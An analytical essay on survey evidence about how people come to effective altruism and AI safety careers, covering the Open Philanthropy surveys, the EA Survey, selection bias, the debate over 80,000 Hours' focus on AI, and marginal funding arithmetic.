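Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety and EA projects, ran a survey in 2020. It invited 242 people who were doing longtermist work or seemed likely to, rather than spreading a link. It paid $200 to each of the 217 who completed the questionnaire, which probably took about three hours. Many respondents worked on AI risk or planned to, but others worked on biosecurity or on building the EA community.

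Eli Rose, who ran the survey with Claire Zabel, read each person's account of how they had first met "EA/EA-adjacent ideas" and coded the source. The median age at first exposure was 20, and 27% of those who gave an age were 18 or younger at the time. Personal contact was the most common source, as in that year's EA Survey, and the other routes were broadly similar. Open Philanthropy found somewhat more people from LessWrong and fewer from podcasts (about 2%, compared with 7% in the EA Survey). School and university classes introduced 4% of its respondents and 2% of the EA Survey's, but the confidence intervals a commenter calculated for these two figures overlap.

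The larger share for LessWrong may partly be due to the question's wording, which covered "EA-adjacent" ideas, including LessWrong's writing on rationality and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on existential risk. Someone who read LessWrong at 17 and first heard of effective altruism from a friend at 20 would count under LessWrong in this survey, but should have answered "Personal contact" in the EA Survey.

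Respondents also named the few influences that had most increased the good they expected to do. Organisations received roughly 40% of the credit and interactions with specific people about 30%. Books, blogs and other content received 15%, and groups and discussion platforms 10%. EA groups at four universities (Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard) received 40–55% of the credit given to all EA groups. The EA Survey does not weight influences in a comparable way.

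In 2023, Open Philanthropy asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their current career, without giving them a list to choose from. A member of its capacity-building team, which funds efforts to bring people into the field, published the results in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026).

| Influence | Named in top four | People |
|---|---|---|
| University group | 25% | 82 |
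| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| EA Global or EAGx | 12% | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| SERI MATS | 2% | 6 |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 2% | 5 |

University groups ranked above 80,000 Hours here, whereas in the 2024 EA Survey nearly twice as many respondents called 80,000 Hours important as called an EA group important. Respondents here had to recall their influences unprompted and could name only four, so an organisation that had helped many of them a little would do worse than on a checklist. The university groups category may also include both EA groups and AI safety groups, as the table does not separate them.

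The last two rows cover AI safety programmes. MATS, as it is now called, pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, and AGI Safety Fundamentals was an introductory course. Their low figures are weak evidence of their influence today, because the answers mainly reflect 2020 to 2022, when both were new.

### What the funder's selection does to the results

In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people recommended by advisers who were well connected in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity and thought these people's careers especially valuable. It also wanted invitees to know EA and related ideas well enough, or to have close enough ties to the community, that they would not find the questions strange. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that this approach missed many people its advisers did not know. Because it chose people partly for their familiarity with EA, the results can't show what share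 of AI safety workers came through EA. About 90% of invitees responded, so people declining can't have biased the results much, but a high response rate doesn't correct for bias in who was invited.

The delay before people came to the advisers' attention also affects which years the survey covers. Open Philanthropy wanted to survey people who had become promising since mid-2017, but the median respondent had first encountered the ideas in 2015. Rose thought most of the influences recorded in the survey dated from 2015 to 2018.

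He also called the results primarily "data about success stories". Suppose one university group has 200 members and another has 20, and five people from each go into AI safety. If all ten answer the survey, the two groups get equal credit, although members of the smaller one went into AI safety at ten times the rate. People who went to a group, disliked it and lost interest in AI safety are not in the sample.

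Some of the 2023 respondents came from organisations that do capacity-building work, which would tend to raise the figures for groups, events and courses. Respondents also knew the funder was asking, so they may have thought more readily of things it paid for. Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding. This is good evidence that these programmes mattered to many people the funder already knew, but much weaker evidence about the field as a whole.

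### People who come to AI safety without EA

A machine learning researcher who moves to a safety team after reading technical papers, or a civil servant who starts working on AI policy because a minister needs advice, may have no connection to EA. The EA Survey misses many of these people, and Open Philanthropy's advisers probably would too.

The share of people who enter AI safety without going through EA has probably grown. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* gives its author's impression that before 2023 many more people doing valuable AI safety work had come through EA, and that it is now more common to encounter AI safety directly. It describes the career of Adam Kaufman, who joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety group, met a Redwood Research researcher at a retreat, went through MATS and now works at Redwood. The account does not mention EA. The author chose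 these stories to illustrate what helps people, so they can't show how common such a path is.

People missing from the survey could change the figures a great deal. Suppose half of all AI safety workers resemble the 2023 survey's respondents and 25% of them would name a university group, while only 5% of the other half would. The share for the whole field would be 15%. If people like the respondents made up only a fifth of the field, the share would be 9%.

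Application data from training programmes could narrow this range. MATS and BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, attract people early in their careers in the field, including some with no link to EA. Neither appears to have published intake figures for 2025 or 2026 that show applicants' earlier contact with EA. Such figures would still leave out people hired directly by AI companies or governments.

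## How the figures are used in outreach and funding decisions

Sleegers and Moss report that a number of EA organisations use the survey to inform their decisions every year. Moss encourages them to ask for results relevant to their work, and says his team can often produce a custom analysis within a day. Few of these analyses are public. Respondents have not agreed to let the team share their raw answers, except in some cases with 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA Global and supports local groups. Other organisations have to ask the team to answer their questions. The team mentions "a large number of private analyses" in the comments on *EA Survey 2022*, and Davis and colleagues report that most of its other projects are private commissions too.

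Organisations also influence which questions the survey includes. The 2019 wave included a question about how many people in EA a respondent could turn to for help. Moss later said the team cut it because space was short and the core organisations that send in requests had not prioritised it.

### Decisions that cite the survey

The clearest public example is a $5,000 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund to a Czech EA group, to give books to young people who do well in science and maths competitions. In the fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant report, fund manager Buck Shlegeris's first reason for the grant was that books influence many people who get involved in EA, and he cited the 23% of respondents in the 2020 survey who called a book important. He also thought that books lead to deeper engagement than videos or articles, and that the group would do the job well.

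The survey was therefore one of several reasons for a grant that made up 0.4% of the money in that round. The 23% figure is also weaker support than it looks, because it comes from people who read a book and then joined EA, and does not measure how many prize-winning students would open a book they had not asked for.

*Rethink Priorities Impact Survey* (Dullaghan, 2019) reports what 47 funders and other decision-makers thought of the organisation's research. Fifteen said the EA Survey had changed their beliefs, more than for any other project, but respondents credited it with only one donation, one change in research, no hires and four other actions whose details are not public. Since the EA Survey covers much more than routes into EA, these actions may have had nothing to do with recruitment.

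80,000 Hours has used the figures to show donors what it achieves. In *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising*, Bowerman (2023) asked for $1.2 million and noted that 58% of respondents in 2022 had called the organisation important for getting involved in EA. The same appeal cited Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey and 604 changes of career plan that people said they might not have made without 80,000 Hours. Open Philanthropy had already paid for 80% of the general budget for the period. The organisation closed the round in March 2024, but there is no public record of whether the EA Survey persuaded anyone to give.

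80,000 Hours seems to base its spending decisions on data other than the EA Survey. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, it listed a good result in the 2024 survey among its main updates, but it attributed a cut in spending on paid digital ads and YouTube sponsorships to an internal impact analysis (80,000 Hours, 2025). Arden Koehler, a member of its leadership team, has said that building EA was never a target in the previous five years. The organisation still sometimes uses its effect on EA's growth as one proxy for its impact, partly because those data are available and data on people's later careers are hard to collect.

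No public decision by CEA or Coefficient Giving is clearly based on the survey. CEA uses Rethink Priorities' models of how local groups grow, but a different team built those, and Davis and colleagues do not connect them with the EA Survey. CEA also counts its own participants. Li, McCurdy and colleagues report in *CEA is growing again* that 25% more people engaged with its programmes in 2025. Coefficient Giving evaluates its grants partly with its own surveys from 2020 and 2023. Either organisation may well have used private analyses of the EA Survey, but outsiders can't tell what difference they made.

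### What helped people have an impact

In April 2024, a report on funding for EA's community-building organisations led to an argument about the value of 80,000 Hours. One commenter cited the survey's finding that about half of respondents had called it important for getting involved. Another thought the answers to a different question were "if anything, even more relevant to assessing impact". In 2022, that question was what had most influenced respondents' "personal ability to have a positive impact" within the last 12 months.

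| Influence | 2022 | 2024 | 2024, high engagement | 2024, low engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 40.9% | 42.3% | 60.9% | 17.9% |
| 80,000 Hours | 31.4% | 34.1% | 31.9% | 37.1% |
| EA groups | 19.8% | 18.2% | 23.8% | 10.9% |

Unlike the first-heard question, the question about what helped respondents have an impact can capture help from a career adviser who finds someone a job years after they heard of EA. Answers to the two questions differ most for conferences. Hardly anyone first hears of EA at EA Global, but in 2024, 22.9% of respondents said that EA Global or one of its regional versions (EAGx) had helped them have an impact in the past year.

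The small rises between the two waves probably mean nothing, because respondents could choose at most three influences in 2022 but as many as they liked in 2024. The average number chosen rose from 2.36 to 2.69. As a share of all choices, personal contact fell from 17.3% to 15.7% and groups from 8.4% to 6.8%.

In the 2022 results, longtermists were more likely than people who favoured nearer-term causes to choose personal contact, EA Global, groups, LessWrong and one-to-one calls with 80,000 Hours. People who favoured nearer-term causes were more likely to choose GiveWell, newsletters and the 80,000 Hours job board. Much of this difference probably reflects engagement, since highly engaged respondents differed from the rest in the same way. Still, for someone who wants to help people already worried about AI, this comparison is more useful than knowing where they first heard of EA.

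A serious weakness of the question is that respondents judge their own impact. A critic in the 2024 discussion accepted that 80,000 Hours had "a tremendous influence" on the community but objected that influence is not impact. On this view, an organisation that puts AI first will often steer people away from work that is more valuable by the standards of other worldviews. Moss replied that people with many different priorities could value introductions, useful contacts and help staying involved, and that non-longtermists also reported these benefits.

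Moss is right that the benefits are broad, but this does not answer the objection. Someone who leaves a malaria charity for AI safety on the advice of 80,000 Hours may sincerely say the advice increased their impact, but a person who thinks AI risk is exaggerated would count the move as a loss. The time limit is also a problem, because a student group that changed someone's career in 2019 gets no credit in 2024 unless it also helped them in the past year.

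### Active and passive outreach

For the 2024 wave, Moss and Sleegers also tried to find out how often people hear of EA because somebody set out to tell them. They read 1,196 written accounts of first contact and sorted them into three groups:

| Type of first contact | Accounts | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active outreach | 373 | 31.2% | An advertisement, an EA group, a podcast appearance by a prominent EA |
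| Passive outreach | 287 | 24.0% | Searching for "effective careers" and finding an EA website |
| Neither | 536 | 44.8% | A friend, a news article by someone outside EA |

Many accounts were brief or mixed several influences, so the coding involved some guesswork. A person who seems to find a book by chance may have found it because a publicist got it into shops. A friend who recommends the 80,000 Hours website could belong in more than one group. Moss and Sleegers counted friends under "neither", although they accepted that people might count telling a friend about EA as outreach.

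That choice affects how a funder should read the 44.8%. If outreach had stopped ten years ago, many of the friends who told others about EA would never have heard of it themselves. If every account under "neither" went back to someone reached through outreach, the 660 people in the first two groups would account for the other 536 as well, or about 0.8 extra people each. The true figure must be lower, because some people read about EA in the news and some chains of friends began without any outreach.

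A reader wondered whether active outreach brings in more engaged people, which would be surprising, since people who go looking for EA presumably want something from it. Moss checked and found no strong relationship between active outreach and engagement. He suggested that two effects may cancel out, because groups approach people who were not looking for EA but offer them a lot of personal contact, while books mostly attract people who are already interested but offer them none.

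### The dispute over 80,000 Hours' focus on AI

The distinction between active and passive outreach became important in March 2025, when readers of the 2024 results asked how 80,000 Hours' focus on AI would affect EA's growth. Koehler personally guessed that the organisation would contribute at least slightly less to that growth than it otherwise would have. University groups might hesitate to recommend it to students with other interests, and its articles might put less emphasis on EA ways of thinking. Koehler had already dropped a planned update to its article on building EA. But 80,000 Hours still meant to explain its concern about AI with EA-style reasoning, and had no plans to cut its links to the community. It also hoped to attract more people interested in AI, including older people. Another commenter doubted that they would make up for the readers it lost.

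Moss forecast a fall of less than 30% in people first hearing of EA through 80,000 Hours by the next survey. He was fairly optimistic because about half of the people who had first heard of EA there came through passive outreach, which could continue. For example, people could still find the site by searching for "ethical career". He would expect a fall close to 100% if a wholly active form of outreach, such as EA groups, shut down.

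This did not reassure the commenter titotal, who argued that in two years, someone looking for an ethical career may find that nearly every recent article and job on the site is about AI, conclude that EA is too, and leave. They might have been an excellent recruit for an animal charity. AI safety could also lose people, since some people now worried about AI joined EA because of its work on malaria nets and only later took the arguments about AI seriously.

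Moss generally agreed with the second point, because so many longtermists had once prioritised another cause. But he was less sure that visitors would see an AI-only site within two years, since the older articles would still be there. Another commenter suspected that many of those longtermists would go straight to longtermist work if they arrived today.

titotal's objection seems right about how passive outreach works. People who arrive by searching decide within minutes whether a site is for them, so what they find there matters a great deal. How many would leave is much less clear. By September 2025, people had already spent more than twice as many hours on 80,000 Hours' content that year as in the whole of 2024, mainly because of its videos. The audience had not shrunk, but hours of viewing do not show how many viewers went on to join EA or work on AI safety.

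The next survey may not settle the matter either, if readers look only at the share for all respondents. If 20% of respondents joined after the change, none of them through 80,000 Hours, and the rest answered as people did in 2024, the organisation's share would drop from 15.8% to 12.6%. That is a fall of 20%, so Moss's forecast would look correct even though 80,000 Hours had stopped bringing anyone in. The share could also fall by about 27% solely because the organisation no longer sent people to the survey, judging by the test that excluded its referrals from the 2024 data. Moss said he would need to control for this. The newest cohort's answers would provide a better test than the overall share.

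Some leaders would prefer AI safety outreach to depend less on EA. Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of EA community-building organisations. They tended to agree that most outreach about AI should not present EA ideas, and that the field should include many more people who are not into EA. An organisation that succeeded in following this advice could bring hundreds of people into AI safety without changing the EA Survey's results.

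### Where the next dollar should go

A funder who knows that 80,000 Hours introduces more people to EA than groups do still doesn't know which of the two should get the next grant.

| | Website | Workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Spending this year | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Recruits this year | 200 | 20 |
| Average cost per recruit | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Extra recruits from another $100,000 | 8 | 10 |
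| Cost per extra recruit | $12,500 | $10,000 |
| Extra recruits who would have come anyway | 3 | 6 |
| Extra recruits who would not have come | 5 | 4 |
| Cost per recruit who would not have come | $20,000 | $25,000 |

In a survey of all 220 recruits, the website would have ten times the workshops' share. It is also cheaper on average. But it already reaches most people who search for careers advice, so the extra money would go on advertisements to less interested people. The workshops have a waiting list and could fill more places at once, so they are the better use of the extra money. However, the students on a waiting list are keen, and six of the ten would have found another way in. If the funder counts only people who would otherwise have stayed away, the website is again the better use. The survey can help with the second row of the table, but it has no data on costs or on whether people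 would have come without a particular route.

Real costs can rise in the same way. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the 2025 review, calculated that 80,000 Hours had spent $14.9 for each hour people engaged with its content in 2022 and $18.0 in 2024. Total spending went from $6.66 million to $10.4 million, and engagement from 446,000 hours to 579,000. The additional hours therefore cost:

($10.4m − $6.66m) / (579,000 − 446,000) ≈ $28 each

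The figure is rough because some of the money paid for work that doesn't produce such hours, like matching candidates with employers. In 2023, Bowerman acknowledged diminishing returns but thought further growth was still well worth the cost. The jump in viewing in 2025 also shows that a new kind of product can quickly change the marginal return.

Outreach that costs a lot per recruit can still be worth funding if the recruits are valuable enough. At the 2024 forum, leaders estimated that gaining someone with the potential of a typical junior hire was worth, on average, about $2 million to the community. Rethink Priorities concluded that a project with a 10% chance of one such recruit a year might justify a budget of $200,000. This applies only to recruits who would not have joined otherwise, so if half would have joined anyway, the justified budget halves. The valuations are also shaky,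 because individual answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000 and some respondents found the questions too difficult.

Spending on a route can also directly raise the share of people who enter through it. A commenter on *EA Survey 2022* estimated that Open Philanthropy had spent at least $211 million on longtermist community growth, including $2.6 million on marketing by 80,000 Hours in 2022. The commenter expected this spending to make the funded routes grow. A funder that gave more to a route because its share had grown would partly be responding to its own earlier grants.

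Bowerman reported that changes in marketing spending had been the best predictor of changes in time spent on the website, which supports the commenter's reasoning. It is less clear how much of the rise in 80,000 Hours' share came from marketing. Some of the 2022 marketing spending came too late in the year to have much effect on that year's survey. Among 2022 respondents who explained how they had found 80,000 Hours, far more described searching on their own than seeing an advertisement, although some of those searches may have led them to a Google ad.
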